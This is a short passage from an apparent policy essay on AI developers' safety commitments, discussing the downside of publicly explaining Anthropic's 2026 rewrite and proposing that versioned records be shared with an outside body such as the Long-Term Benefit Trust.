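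Publicly explaining a retreat from commitments can also do harm. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate. A detailed explanation makes this easier, because a competitor can borrow the argument even if its circumstances are different. This objection seems weaker for internal records, which competitors cannot read.

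Leaders who can change a rule can usually also edit the record that explains it. A developer should therefore keep every version of each record and give a copy to someone outside management, such as the board's secretary or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This would take a few hours a year.
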